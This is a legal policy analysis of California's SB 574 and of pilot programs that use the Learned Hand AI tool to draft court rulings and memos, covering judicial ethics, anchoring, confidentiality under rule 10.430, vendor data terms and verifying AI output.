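Senate Bill 574 became chapter 858 of California's 2026 statutes on September 30. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 574* (2026), imposes no duties on judicial officers, in their use of AI or otherwise, although the bill's title mentions them.

| | Attorneys | Arbitrators | Judicial officers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegation | May not delegate the practice of law to generative AI | May not delegate any part of their decision-making to it | No provision |
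| Confidentiality | May not enter nonpublic information into a system open to people they have not authorized | No AI provision | No provision |
| Accuracy | Must take reasonable steps to verify output and correct errors; must personally verify citations in court filings | No AI provision | No provision |
| Disclosure | Must tell the court about AI use in all documents submitted to it | Must tell the parties before relying on AI-generated information from outside the record | No provision |

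The part about judges is new section 180 of the Code of Civil Procedure. Its single sentence requires the Judicial Council to "publicly revisit, and revise as necessary" Standard 10.80 to reflect the further development of generative AI. The section sets no deadline and does not define a public review. The council could comply by holding one and deciding that the standard needs no changes.

Section 180 also doesn't make the standard's recommendations mandatory. It doesn't mention rule 10.430, so it doesn't change the division between binding policies for court staff and advice for judges.

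The bill has no urgency clause and sets no start date, so under California's usual timetable it takes effect on January 1, 2027, shortly before the Los Angeles pilot is due to end.

The bill may affect the pilots more through the courts' research attorneys, because its duties apply to any attorney who uses generative AI "to assist in the practice of law," a phrase it doesn't define. Legislators were mainly concerned with lawyers who represent clients, and a court might hold that preparing a memo for a judge is not practicing law in this sense. If the bill does cover research attorneys, they would have a statutory duty to verify Learned Hand's output. They might also have to tell the judge they used the tool, because the bill requires disclosure to the court for "all documents submitted to the court." The local use policies can leave internal memos without a disclosure requirement, but Los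 Angeles and Riverside could avoid the uncertainty by adding one themselves.

Lawyers disagree about how much the ban on delegation covers. Artificial Lawyer's *California SB 574* (2026) presents an argument that the ban is absolute, so supervising the AI would not make delegation permissible. On that view, an attorney could delegate little beyond clerical work, and could not delegate drafting advice or even finding the right form. *SB 574 Advances* (2026), a note by the law firm Farella Braun + Martel, predicts that the ban will do little to deter lawyers from using AI as a tool.

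The text better supports the firm's position. Immediately after the ban, the law sets conditions for attorneys who use AI to assist them, including a duty to check AI-supplied citations. Those conditions would have little purpose if the ban already covered research and drafting. The law still doesn't define where assistance ends and delegation begins, and the canons leave the same question open for judges.

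### How judges entered the bill and left it

Senate Bill 574 began as a minor change to a law on University of California reports and then became a housing bill, according to the successive summaries in CalMatters' *SB 574* (2026). By January 5, 2026, Senator Thomas Umberg had turned it into a bill about how attorneys and arbitrators use generative AI.

The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 574* (2026), an analysis for a January hearing, explains that the bill was modeled on Standard 10.80, the guidance for judges, and on the court decision that fined a Los Angeles lawyer for fabricated quotations. The bill would make recommendations for judges into legal duties for lawyers, but it does not cover judges.

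An amendment on June 22 added a provision that would have required judicial officers in civil and criminal cases to disclose whether they, or anyone else involved in researching or drafting a ruling, had relied on generative AI. It would have covered a research attorney's memo as well as a judge's own use of the tool, so it could have applied to both pilots in any live case. It would not have limited how much of the ruling AI could write.

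Umberg defended the bill on grounds of transparency and told legislators that AI is helpful but fallible, so a human must be responsible for whatever it produces (Daily Journal, *AI ethics bill for courts moves ahead in Assembly committee*, 2026). The Assembly Judiciary Committee approved the bill 7–0 on June 30. The newspaper reported that the Judicial Council had adopted "similar rules" for judges the year before, but Standard 10.80 only recommends that judges consider disclosure.

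The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 574* (2026), an analysis for a July 1 hearing, already lists an agreed amendment replacing the requirement with a review of Standard 10.80 every two years. The final bill also dropped the two-year interval. It passed the Assembly 75–0 on August 31, and the Senate accepted the Assembly's changes 39–0 the same day.

The analysis gives no reason for removing the judges' duty. It lists only one opponent of the bill, the American Arbitration Association, and no court or judges' group on either side. The courts may have raised concerns privately; *AI's impact in California courts* (Adams and Klein, 2026) had described a dispute between judges and the legislature over AI that April. Alternatively, Umberg may have decided that the Judicial Council was better placed to write the rule.

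Adams and Klein describe the wider dispute as judges' independence and efficiency versus transparency and public accountability. The task force's case for leaving judges discretion supports independence and efficiency.

That argument is stronger against a law controlling how judges reason than against one requiring them to disclose their use of AI. The legislature already regulates judges' duties. The duty to decide assigned cases comes from section 170 of the Code of Civil Procedure, according to the commentary to canon 3B(1), and other sections govern when judges must step aside. An AI disclosure law would have been a modest addition. After the amendment, judges will have no statutory duty to tell lawyers that they used AI to help write a ruling, although lawyers in Los Angeles will have to tell the court when they used it to help write a brief.

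### Whether Learned Hand is like a law clerk

The best argument that the canons allow Learned Hand to draft rulings is that human assistants already draft them. The canons let judges consult research attorneys. The court's spokesman likens the tool to such help, and Shlomo Klapper, the company's founder, presents it as a clerk for judges who cannot afford one. The presiding judge has promised that the tool will not replace or compromise independent judicial decisions.

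Comparing the tool to a research attorney is fair in some respects. Litigants rarely know how much of a ruling a research attorney wrote. Schwartz, the judge who called for open evaluation of such tools, acknowledges that judges use their clerks and research attorneys in different ways and generally don't disclose how. A judge who signs a draft without reading the papers has the same ethical problem whether a research attorney or Learned Hand wrote it. If the judge reads the papers and reaches a decision, it is not obvious why the source of the first draft should matter.

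Kralik, the retired Los Angeles judge who wants the court to stop funding the tool, worries about the loss of direct supervision and about how the program reads cases. Lawyers often disagree about which parts of an opinion are binding and which are passing remarks. Judges will resolve these disagreements differently, and he thinks the appellate courts make better law when they can compare the results. If most of a court's judges start from the same program's reading, they may all miss the same alternative.

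Klapper sees consistency as a benefit. Kralik quotes him as hoping that people will get "the same justice" in Richmond, Virginia, as in Richmond, California. This view has some merit, because a party's chances should not depend heavily on which judge gets the case. But the two states have different laws, and if a courtwide tool misread a leading case on slip-and-fall claims, the error could affect every motion on those claims until somebody noticed.

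Learned Hand uses samples of a judge's writing, which might make its drafts less uniform than Kralik fears. A consistent error may also be easier to find and correct than scattered human ones, if the court is looking for it. A shared mistake would do limited damage with six judges using the tool, but it would be much more serious if all of the roughly 155 judges who hear civil cases in Los Angeles used it.

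Kralik argues more broadly that humans should do the judging. He points out that the California Constitution requires judges to be persons qualified by bar membership or earlier judicial service, and that state statutes give judges the duty to hear and decide cases. He accepts that humans get tired, hold biases and make mistakes that AI might not. But he says human judges work in the open, can show mercy, and must answer to appellate courts and the Commission on Judicial Performance, which disciplines judges. He doubts that anyone could measure a program's impartiality, or that a litigant could find the programmers and hold them to account.

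This is a convincing argument against an AI judge, but neither pilot involves one. It applies less to a tool whose drafts a human judge must review, because that judge remains just as accountable for the ruling. Kralik responds that a person can hold the office while software does more and more of the thinking. He wants judges to be free to refuse the tool, and he objects to programs that litigants can't use to check the judge's work, since they can do so with Westlaw and Lexis.

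Arthur Gilbert, a retired appellate justice who once sat on the Los Angeles trial court, fears that AI could erode judges' ability to think for themselves and decide cases (*'The horror! The horror!'*, 2026). He also cites a warning from James Mixon, a managing attorney at the state Court of Appeal, that AI can act as an "invisible co-judge" and make it harder for the public to examine a judge's reasons. For over a decade, Gilbert helped teach new judges how to decide cases that no statute or precedent clearly resolves. A judge who always starts from a finished draft would get less practice at deciding such cases.

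Gilbert gives no evidence that judges lose these skills, and research attorneys' drafts seem to pose some of the same risk. He had ChatGPT write two paragraphs of the column, one of them in his style. He judged the result "Not bad" and wondered whether he had just proved or disproved his point.

The clerk comparison therefore supports using Learned Hand to assist a judge, within the limits that apply to a human assistant. It gives less reason to trust the tool's recommendations. A judge may rely on a research attorney partly because they have worked together for years, while the six judges in the pilot have used the tool for only a few months. The comparison works differently in Riverside, where attorneys use the tool and judges don't. A good attorney may catch the software's mistakes before the judge sees them, but the judge may then trust the whole memo as much as they trust the attorney,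 including the parts the attorney barely checked.

### Whether a draft anchors the judge

Even a conscientious judge may be drawn toward the first ruling proposed, an effect psychologists call anchoring. Nathan Hochman, the Los Angeles County district attorney, warned that reading computer-generated tentative rulings could "predispose" a judge to the result, and an unnamed judge raised the same concern.

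Experiments have found strong anchoring effects in judges, though the best-known ones used numbers rather than draft rulings. For *Inside the Judicial Mind* (2001), Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich gave 167 federal magistrate judges a description of a man who could no longer walk after a delivery truck hit him. One group only said how much they would award him. The other group first ruled on a motion to dismiss the case, which claimed it was worth less than $75,000, the minimum for that kind of federal suit. The motion had no merit given his injuries, but the judges who ruled on it awarded an average of $882,000, about 29 percent less than the $1,249,000 average in the first group.

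In *Playing Dice with Criminal Sentences*, Englich, Mussweiler and Strack (2006) used an openly meaningless anchor. German legal professionals read about a shoplifting case and rolled dice to set the prosecutor's sentencing demand. The researchers had loaded the dice to total 3 or 9. The average sentence was 5.3 months among participants who rolled a 3 and 7.8 months among those who rolled a 9.

*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang, Greiner and colleagues, 2023), a field experiment on an actual algorithm, found much less influence. The experiment covered hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin, on whether to release people after arrest. The judge received a computer-generated risk assessment, with a recommendation, in some cases, chosen effectively at random. Providing the assessment made little overall difference to the judge's decisions.

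None of these experiments tested a written draft from a language model, so they can't show how strongly Learned Hand would influence a ruling. The first two are most relevant to motions in which the judge sets a number, such as motions for attorney fees, which Riverside named as troublesome. If a memo proposes $60,000, the judge may award an amount closer to that than the evidence alone would suggest. The effect could be smaller for summary judgment, because the judge applies legal tests and either grants or denies the motion.

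The Wisconsin result is some reassurance that judges don't automatically follow a machine, but a risk score is easy to set aside, and the judge in that study had no opinion to write. A judge who rejects a complete draft ruling has to write another, which takes time that an overloaded judge may not have. A draft also comes with reasons and citations, which can make a doubtful conclusion look settled.

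Research attorneys' memos presumably anchor judges too. Whether Learned Hand makes the problem worse could depend on when the judge sees its answer. A judge who starts with the draft may read the briefs mainly to confirm it, while one who first reads the briefs and notes a provisional view can compare the draft with that view. The public accounts of the Los Angeles review requirement do not say whether judges must read the papers first.

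A hearing offers another chance to correct the judge's first impression, but an uncontested tentative ruling can become the order without one.

### From summary to proposed outcome

Schwartz describes a range of possible uses, from preparing summaries and organizing information to the "far more consequential" task of generating proposed analyses and rulings. Tasks further along this range leave less independent work for the judge. The canons and Senate Bill 574 barely address the individual steps, so the limits in this table are interpretations of general language, and no California ethics opinion has confirmed them.

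| Task for the tool | What the judge still does | Judges under the canons | Arbitrators under SB 574 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarize the papers | Analyzes the issues, decides and explains the ruling | Probably allowed, if the judge still considers the evidence and arguments | Probably allowed |
| Research the law and write a memo | Weighs the analysis and decides | Unclear; the task force left research and outlining open | Unclear |
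| Draft a ruling after the judge has chosen the outcome | Checks that the reasons are sound and are the judge's own | Unclear; the task force thought having AI write opinions was probably forbidden | Unclear |
| Propose the outcome and draft the ruling | Accepts, changes or rejects the proposal | Forbidden if the judge adopts it without deciding independently; otherwise unclear | Probably forbidden |

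Even summaries, the safest use, can affect the result. In the supermarket case, suppose the summary leaves out the employee's testimony about walking past the spill 20 minutes before the fall. A judge who relies on it may conclude that the supermarket had no warning and grant summary judgment. The judge would have made the decision personally, but without considering the most important evidence. The Assembly privacy committee's analysis of Senate Bill 574 warns that AI systems can miss key information that traditional human review would find.

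Research memos and draft rulings are hard to rank by how much of the decision the tool makes. A research attorney's memo normally recommends an outcome. If Learned Hand supplies that recommendation, it has more influence on the decision than if it drafts a ruling on the judge's instructions. Riverside has decided not to use the tool for tentative rulings, but that alone doesn't ensure that the tool's role stays limited. The court would also have to keep it from recommending who should win, and neither the court nor the press has said whether it does.

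Drafting a ruling can also mean two different things. A judge might read the papers, decide to deny summary judgment because of the employee's testimony, and ask the tool to put that reasoning into a first draft. Or the judge might upload the papers and ask for a tentative ruling, in which case the tool has to decide which side wins before it can write the draft. Only the first clearly leaves the decision with the judge. The company's description of its product, in which users upload case documents and receive a first draft of a ruling, is closer to the second.

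A court could set a clearer limit than the canons do. ADR Services, the private arbitration and mediation company Kralik is affiliated with, bars the people who hear its cases from delegating factual findings, legal conclusions, credibility judgments or the drafting of awards to AI. Kralik wants courts to adopt similar principles. If applied to judges, that policy would still allow summaries and much legal research, but it would prohibit the drafts of tentative rulings that Los Angeles is paying to test.

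A less restrictive rule would let the tool draft only after the judge had read the papers and recorded an outcome with brief reasons. This would make it easier to show that the judge had decided personally. It would still save some time, but less than asking for a complete proposed ruling, because reading the papers is often much of the work. Neither Los Angeles nor Riverside has said publicly that it follows such a rule.

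## Deciding what case material may be entered

Before a research attorney uploads a case file to Learned Hand, the court has to decide whether the tool is a "public generative AI system." Rule 10.430's ban on entering nonpublic information applies only to public systems, as does the matching recommendation for judges in Standard 10.80.

If Learned Hand is a public system, staff may not upload large parts of an ordinary case file. If it isn't, the rule's confidentiality clause doesn't stop them from uploading even a sealed exhibit, although sealing orders and privacy laws still apply.

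### What makes a system public

The Judicial Council of California's *Rule 10.430. Generative artificial intelligence use policies* (2025) defines a system as public if it "allows anyone other than court staff or judicial officers to access the data" that a court enters, or "to use that data to train AI systems." Even a product sold only to courts would be public if its maker could train models on the courts' files.

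The definition has an exception for systems that a court creates or manages. The secure environment for testing advanced models that Ho and Martin (2026) propose in *An AI Playground for the Courts* would probably qualify, because the judiciary would control it. Learned Hand probably doesn't qualify, because the company runs it as a cloud service, and helping to develop such a product doesn't amount to managing it. According to Learned Hand's Los Angeles announcement, the Michigan Supreme Court and trial courts in 10 states also use the company's technology.

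The task force based the definition on a suggestion from the San Francisco Superior Court. In its June 2025 report to the Judicial Council of California, the task force said the new wording would help people identify the security features and data policies to look for in a system. This implies that a commercial product can be nonpublic, depending on both its contract terms and its technical controls.

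### Whether the company's employees are outsiders

A Learned Hand engineer might need to open a court's files to fix a fault or find out why a summary went wrong. Whether this access makes the system public depends on whether the engineer counts as court staff. Under the rule, court staff includes contractors and "any other persons working for or on behalf of the court."

The company is a contractor in the ordinary sense, but the engineer is its employee and may serve several courts at once. The broader phrase could still cover an engineer working on the court's account, and this is probably the better reading. If a supplier's technicians always counted as outsiders, almost any hosted product would be public, and comparing data policies would have little point.

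If the company's engineers count as court staff, the court would have to apply its local use policy to them. The company could also arguably train a model on court files without the system counting as public, because the training test uses the same words as the access test.

The task force almost certainly did not intend that result. It worried that one user's information might appear in answers to another, which could happen no matter who did the training. A court can avoid the problem by prohibiting training in its contract.

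### The three model suppliers

The contractor argument is weaker for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which make the language models behind the tool. To summarize a motion, the tool has to send at least some of the motion's text to a model. That text may go to the model's maker or to a cloud company that hosts the model. Either company would normally be working for Learned Hand, so it is hard to argue that its employees work on behalf of the court.

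It is less clear whether these suppliers "access" the data. A model must process text to summarize it, but nobody at the supplier has to read it. Federal courts have disagreed on a similar question when deciding whether people who used AI had given up legal protection for confidential material. The law firm Proskauer contrasts two rulings. In *Heppner*, Judge Rakoff treated an AI platform as a third party because its terms of service permitted disclosure of user data. Another court reasoned that ChatGPT and similar programs "are tools, not persons," even if they have administrators in the background. Neither ruling interprets California's rule, but *Heppner* suggests that a supplier's terms can matter even if no employee reads the file.

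It also matters how long a supplier keeps case material, because it may be able to read any copy it retains. The Illinois ARDC, which regulates that state's lawyers, advises them to find out how long an AI tool keeps information. Its ideal is "zero data retention," meaning that the underlying model never retains a lawyer's information and the provider erases it from its servers as soon as the lawyer deletes it. The ARDC warns that some business-class products don't support this, so a court can't assume that a paid account is enough.

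A legal technology company can limit what data its suppliers can access. LexisNexis (2024) said it had opted out of certain Microsoft monitoring features so that OpenAI could not access or retain confidential customer data. Learned Hand might have similar arrangements. The court needs the terms that govern Learned Hand's own accounts with each supplier, because a company that builds products on these models may have different settings or terms from other business customers.

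If those terms prohibit training, prevent employees from reading court material and require its immediate deletion, there is a good argument that the suppliers don't access the data in the sense that concerned the task force. If a supplier can keep prompts and have its employees review them, the system is probably public.

### What the company's standard license allows

The signed contracts should answer most of these questions, but public accounts of the two pilots don't give the contracts' data terms. CalMatters reports other parts of the Los Angeles contract but nothing about training, retention or subcontractors. Slayton, the Los Angeles court's executive officer, promised "appropriate safeguards" in the March announcement but didn't name any. The Daily Journal's *Learned Hand founder Shlomo Klapper on AI's role in the judge's chambers* (2026), a notice for a podcast interview, mentions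 safeguards for confidential case materials but doesn't describe them.

In a press release about its contract with the Michigan Supreme Court, Learned Hand (2025) quotes Klapper calling the platform "a closed universe." He was describing the legal authorities that the tool draws on, but a court could mistake the phrase for a claim about who can see its files.

Learned Hand's *End User License Agreement* (2025) is the best public evidence of the company's default terms. It is an unsigned template from May 2025, posted on a software reseller's website. It predates the pilots by nine months, and either court may have negotiated quite different terms. Its standard terms come from a general contract for cloud software, so they may not reflect how the company actually handles court files.

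The template lets the company use customer content to develop, train or improve AI models in its products, including third-party components. The company must first aggregate the content and make commercially reasonable efforts to remove identifying details. A court that signed these terms unchanged would probably be using a public system. The rule has no exception for aggregated, de-identified material, though the company might argue that such material is no longer the data the court entered. Reasonable efforts to remove names from thousands of pages will also sometimes fail.

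| Subject | Company's standard license | What would settle it for a court |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Allowed, subject to the two conditions above | A ban that covers the company and every supplier |
| Access | Company may share confidential information with contractors who need it and accept confidentiality duties | A list of who can open court files, and when |
| Subcontractors | None named; no court approval required | Names of all companies that receive case text |
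| Retention and deletion | Deletion within 60 days if the customer asks when the contract ends; company may keep routine backups | Time limits for the company, its suppliers and their backups |
| Storage | No location given | The location of the servers and who runs them |
| Security breaches | Customer must report compromised accounts; company has no matching duty | A deadline for the company to notify the court |

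The permission to train survives the end of the contract. Deleting the uploaded files would also not undo training that had already happened.

Under one of the less obvious clauses that could cause trouble for a court, the customer promises that it has all the rights needed to submit its content and to allow the uses in the license, which include training. It is hard to see how a court could make that promise about a stranger's medical records, since litigants and witnesses were often compelled to provide the documents it holds.

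The license also lets the company use feedback without restriction and doesn't treat it as customer content. If an attorney reports that the tool confused two diagnoses and quotes the medical report to explain, the company could argue that the quotation is feedback. This risk matters especially in a pilot because users are supposed to report mistakes.

The license caps the company's liability for most claims, apparently including breaches of confidentiality, at the fees for the previous 12 months. At Riverside's price, that would be about $10,000, which might not cover the cost of notifying everyone affected by a serious leak. The written agreement also replaces earlier statements on the same subject, so a safeguard the company promised in a sales meeting would count only if the contract included it.

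Kralik objected to the Los Angeles court giving a private company access to court files to refine its product. The objection is strongest if refining the product includes training on those files. The company could also improve the product by having judges score its drafts, without keeping any case text. The public record doesn't show which method the pilot uses.

### What information is protected

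The rule's examples of personal identifying information include Social Security and driver's license numbers, dates of birth, criminal record identifiers and account numbers. They also include the addresses and phone numbers of parties, victims, witnesses and court personnel. The list also covers the broader categories of medical, psychiatric and financial information, and anything that a court has sealed or that a statute or court rule makes confidential.

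Much of this information is already in public court files. A person without a lawyer normally puts an address and phone number on the first page of every filing, and a suit over an unpaid debt is full of financial information. The rule is unclear about whether staff may enter such details into a public system. It bans entering "confidential, personal identifying, or other nonpublic information," and the word "other" suggests that the ban covers only nonpublic material. But the list has no exception for an address that anyone can read at the courthouse.

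The model policy's optional clause against submitting filed documents to public systems somewhat supports the narrower reading, because a court would need it less if the required clause already excluded most filings. Treating every listed detail as protected is still safer. A phone number on page one of an old lawsuit is public, but few people will find it there, and a chatbot could repeat it to many more.

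San Francisco's court proposed replacing "nonpublic" with "nondisclosable," arguing that information can be nonpublic without being confidential. The task force refused. It told the Judicial Council of California that entering nonpublic information could cause problems even if no law made it confidential, because a public system might train on it and reveal it to other users.

The choice matters for the court's own papers. A judge's notes on which side seems likely to win, or a research attorney's memo, may not be on the rule's list, but both are nonpublic until the judge releases a ruling. Under San Francisco's wording, a court would first have had to work out whether some law prevented their disclosure, whereas under the final rule staff must keep them out of a public system regardless. The restriction covers prompts as well as uploaded files, so an attorney could violate the policy by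 typing "The judge is leaning toward denying this motion."

### An ordinary contract dispute

Suppose a caterer sued a hotel over $180,000 in unpaid invoices, and last year the judge denied the hotel's motion for summary judgment. A research attorney in Los Angeles now wants to run the papers through Learned Hand and compare its draft with the judge's ruling.

Testing on decided motions avoids influencing a case's result, but it doesn't protect the privacy of the people in the file. After the ruling, the local use policy still binds the attorney, and a sealed exhibit normally stays sealed.

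The attorney next asks whether the court has classified Learned Hand as a public system. Individual users shouldn't have to work this out from the contract, and two attorneys might reach different answers.

If the tool is public, the attorney has to decide which parts of the file to enter. The hotel's price list, which is under seal, and the internal memo from the original motion must stay out. The attorney should also remove the bank details on the caterer's invoices and the home address of a former chef who gave a statement. The rest of each invoice is harder to classify, because it is financial information, but the file is public. If the court treats everything on the rule's list as protected, the attorney can't upload the main evidence in the case, so the test isn't worth running.

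If the tool is nonpublic, rule 10.430 allows the attorney to enter the whole file, including the price list. The attorney still has to read the sealing order, which may limit who besides the court can see the exhibit. Giving the company's engineers access could violate the court's own order even if the court complies with the rule.

The parties may also have expected better protection. *Judges' Public AI Bans During Discovery Zero in on Privacy Risk* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) describes two federal cases, *Jeffries v. Harcros Chemicals* and *Morgan v. V2X*, in which judges restricted how litigants could use AI tools on material exchanged before trial. Such orders govern the litigants and might not apply to a court's staff, but the hotel would have good reason to complain if the court uploaded its price list to a tool that the caterer's lawyers were forbidden to use.

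### A probate file

Riverside's pilot includes probate attorneys, whose files can be much more sensitive. Suppose a woman asks the court to make her the conservator of her 84-year-old aunt, who has dementia. A conservator manages the care or finances of an adult who can't do so alone. The niece wants to sell her aunt's house to pay for a nursing home, but her brother objects. A probate attorney wants to use Learned Hand to prepare a research memo.

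| Item in the file | Under the rule, if the system is public | Under the company's standard license |
|---|---|---|
| Niece's petition, with family addresses | Remove addresses and phone numbers, unless the court exempts public filings | Generally allowed |
| Doctor's report on the aunt's memory | Keep out | Barred without authorization if federal health privacy law covers it |
| Bank statements | Keep out | Account numbers barred without authorization |
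| Court investigator's report, confidential by law | Keep out | No specific bar, but any medical details or account numbers may be barred |
| Brother's objection, describing the aunt's illness | Remove the medical details, unless the court exempts public filings | Depends on whether the details count as regulated health information |

The rule lists medical and financial information, so the attorney can apply it without identifying the statute that makes each paper confidential. If the system is public, the attorney may not enter most of the evidence relevant to the memo.

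Removing the aunt's name might not be enough to hide her identity, because an 84-year-old widow with dementia who owns the last orange grove in a small town is easy to identify. The attorney could instead ask a general legal question, such as what a conservator must prove before selling someone's home. That would be safe, but Learned Hand wouldn't be reading the file or linking each statement to the evidence, which are the features that set it apart from an ordinary research tool.

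If the system is nonpublic, the rule would let the attorney upload everything, but the standard license might not. The license bars health information regulated by federal privacy law, financial account numbers and government identification numbers unless the signed terms authorize them, and the template contains no such authorization. The health clause is also hard to apply to a court file, because the federal law mainly regulates health care providers and insurers and may no longer cover a medical report once a family member files it in court.

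Riverside may have negotiated an authorization, or its attorneys may be removing these details or using the tool only for legal questions. The court hasn't said. Removing every account number by hand from several years of bank statements could easily take an attorney more time than the memo would save.

Syncing case files to the tool creates another risk. According to Legaltech Hub's directory entry *Learned Hand AI*, users can upload case materials or sync them from a court's case management system. Someone uploading the niece's petition chooses that document, but a sync could also bring in the investigator's report unless the connection recognizes the court's confidentiality labels and the clerk has applied them correctly.

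### Checks before the first upload

Other courts' orders and contracts can serve as models for reviewing a vendor's data terms. According to Bloomberg Government, the *Morgan* order allows confidential material to be entered into an AI tool only if the tool's terms prohibit training on the material, limit its disclosure to third parties and permit its deletion on request. The order also requires records proving compliance.

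California courts also have stricter vendor terms than Learned Hand's template. Tulare County Superior Court's *Service Contract General Terms and Conditions* requires contractors to get written approval before using subcontractors and makes them responsible for the subcontractors' work. Ventura County Superior Court's *Secure IT Asset Disposition*, whose title refers to disposing of computer equipment, requires a comprehensive information security program. A company that reads live case files should meet at least that standard.

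Before anyone uploads a real file, a court should:

1. Read the signed contract and confirm that it prohibits the company and its suppliers from training on case files, prompts, outputs and feedback.
2. Get a list of every company that receives case text, and require the court's written approval before Learned Hand adds another.
3. Obtain the terms for Learned Hand's accounts with those companies, including how long they keep text and whether their employees can read it.
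4. Decide in writing whether the system is public, and whether the company's employees count as court staff. If they do, have them accept the local use policy.
5. Match the contract to the cases. A court that wants to use the tool in probate needs explicit permission to enter medical and financial records, or a workable way to remove them.
6. Tell users how to treat sealed exhibits, internal memos and personal details in public filings, with examples.
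7. Keep automatic syncing off until the court has tested it on an invented case containing fake sealed and confidential documents.
8. Set deadlines for breach notices and deletion, including backups, and require written proof of deletion.
9. Check that other courts using the product can't see the files, and get permission for an independent security test. The standard license forbids customers to run their own.

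The court should repeat the review whenever Learned Hand changes a model supplier or its terms, because the change could turn a nonpublic system into a public one without users noticing.

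## Checking what the tool writes

Anyone who looks up the sources can spot an invented case in a summary or draft ruling, but nothing in the text shows that the tool left out testimony. California's rules require court staff to look for errors but don't define how thoroughly they must check. Learned Hand hasn't published how often its output is wrong, so courts have to decide how much checking is enough without knowing the tool's error rate.

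### The duty to take "reasonable steps"

Rule 10.430(d)(3) requires every local use policy to make people who create or use AI material "take reasonable steps to verify that the material is accurate." They must also take reasonable steps to correct any errors in the material they use. The duty applies to a research attorney who generates a memo and to a colleague who copies a paragraph from it. Standard 10.80 recommends the same steps to judges deciding cases, even for a memo that a research attorney has already checked.

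The task force added the duty to correct errors after two public commenters noticed that someone could comply with the March 2025 draft by reviewing AI material, finding a mistake and leaving it in. In its June 2025 report to the Judicial Council of California, the task force said it had chosen "take reasonable steps" so that it would be possible to determine whether people had complied. That makes sense, because nobody can prove that a long memo is free of errors, but an attorney can show which cases they opened and which testimony they read.

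For similar reasons, the task force removed the words "complete" and "incomplete." This weakened the rule where AI summaries are hardest to check. In the supermarket case, a summary could leave out the employee's testimony even though every sentence in it was accurate. A court might decide that such a misleading summary is inaccurate as a whole, but the original wording covered omissions much more clearly.

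Neither the rule nor the standard lists the steps that count as reasonable. Senate Bill 574 will be more specific for lawyers, requiring them to personally verify the citations in their court filings. A research attorney could argue that checking the most important citations in a memo is enough, and nothing in rule 10.430 clearly contradicts that.

Williams (2026), in *From Process to Evidence*, finds the same gap in New York's court rules and bar guidance, which tell people to review AI output carefully but give no evidence of where the tools fail. Williams, who works for a New York appellate court, argues that nobody can judge how much review a task needs without knowing how often a tool makes each kind of error and how easily a reader would notice it. In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, a law firm's written policy required lawyers to verify AI output independently, and one of its lawyers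 filed hallucinated material anyway.

New York's interim AI policy for judges and court employees treats general-purpose AI tools as unsuitable for legal research and writing. Approval by the court system's technology division means a product is safe to use, but not that it suits a particular task. California courts could make the same distinction in their local use policies, because the contract review that clears Learned Hand for confidential files does not assess the quality of its legal analysis.

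The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 lets lawyers verify less when earlier testing gives them a reasonable basis for relying on a tool's results. The opinion is a sensible guide to what "reasonable steps" means, though it doesn't govern California court staff. On that reading, an attorney using a new tool without published test results should check nearly everything.

### The tool's own safeguards

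If Klapper's "closed universe" of legal authorities means that the tool can cite only cases from a set collection, it should invent far fewer cases than a general chatbot does. But it could still describe a case incorrectly, and it would miss any relevant case that isn't in the collection.

Learned Hand had already promised that its tool would link to the case file and verify its output repeatedly. In the June podcast interview that the Daily Journal summarized, Judge Riff said the tool links every citation to its source and flags hallucinated or overstated case law.

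The links shorten the search for the right page of a deposition. Flagging overstated cases is harder, because the software has to compare a claim about the law with what the opinion held. Public descriptions of the tool don't explain what happens in a verification pass, how often the flags are right, or whether the model that wrote a draft also checks it. A model that misreads a case while drafting could easily misread it again while checking. Learned Hand uses models from three companies, so it could have one company's model check another's work, but it hasn't said that it does.

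The tool's own checks shouldn't count as the required verification, because the rule gives that duty to court staff and judicial officers. An attorney can learn something about a draft from the fact that the tool raised no flags, but still has to check it.

### Which errors a link would reveal

Williams separates errors of commission, which appear in the text, from errors of omission, where the text leaves something out. Links from statements in the draft to their sources can help only with the first kind. A reader can check a quotation against the original, but has to go back to the briefs to find a missing argument, which means doing some of the work the tool was supposed to save.

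Checking that a citation links to a real case isn't enough, because the case may not support the claim. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that citations should be judged by whether the authority supports the specific claim, given the jurisdiction, the date and the stage of the case. For example, a decision about what a plaintiff must prove at trial may not show what the plaintiff needs to survive summary judgment.

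The table applies this to the supermarket case, with invented errors.

| Error | Example | Would opening the link reveal it? | Would an automatic check reveal it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented case | The draft cites a decision about wet floors that doesn't exist | Yes, because no opinion opens or the wrong one does | Usually |
| Misquotation | The employee said "about 20 minutes," but the draft has "at least 20 minutes" | Yes, if the reader compares the words | Usually, if the software has the original text |
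| Overstated holding | The cited court let a jury decide whether 20 minutes was too long, but the draft says it always is | Only if the reader studies the opinion | Sometimes |
| Missed argument | The supermarket argued that a sign warned the shopper, but the draft never mentions it | No | Only if the software compares the draft with the briefs |
| Missed evidence | The summary leaves out the employee's testimony | No | Only if the software searches the file again for relevant evidence |
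| Wrong standard of review | The draft decides which witness is more believable, which a judge may not do on summary judgment | Usually not, because the linked case may be real and accurately quoted | Possibly, if the software checks the test for that type of motion |

The standard of review is the test for how a court should examine evidence or an earlier decision. Applying the wrong standard can undo a ruling even if all its citations are correct. The error is also easy to miss, because a draft that weighs the witnesses' credibility may read like careful judging even when the standard doesn't allow it.

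Software can look for omissions if it compares the summary with the source. *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (2026) takes this approach, treating hallucinations as inherent in the technology and flagging omissions and unsupported claims for a human reviewer. A second automated reading could catch the missing testimony with little effort. But it would also have to identify the testimony as important, which depends on the supermarket's argument that its employees didn't know about the spill.

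### What independent tests have found

In May 2026, CalMatters reported that Learned Hand tests its tool for accuracy but had not published any results. None appear to have come out since. The best available evidence is therefore about other products and general-purpose models. It can suggest where to look for errors, but not how many Learned Hand's tool makes.

The best-known study, *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025), is already mainly of historical interest. This Stanford study, first released in 2024, found that commercial legal research tools hallucinated on 17 to 33 percent of queries, although their makers had marketed some of them as free of hallucinations. The tools retrieved legal sources before answering, but this did not prevent errors. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) advises caution with the figures because the researchers seem to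 have tested older versions of the tools.

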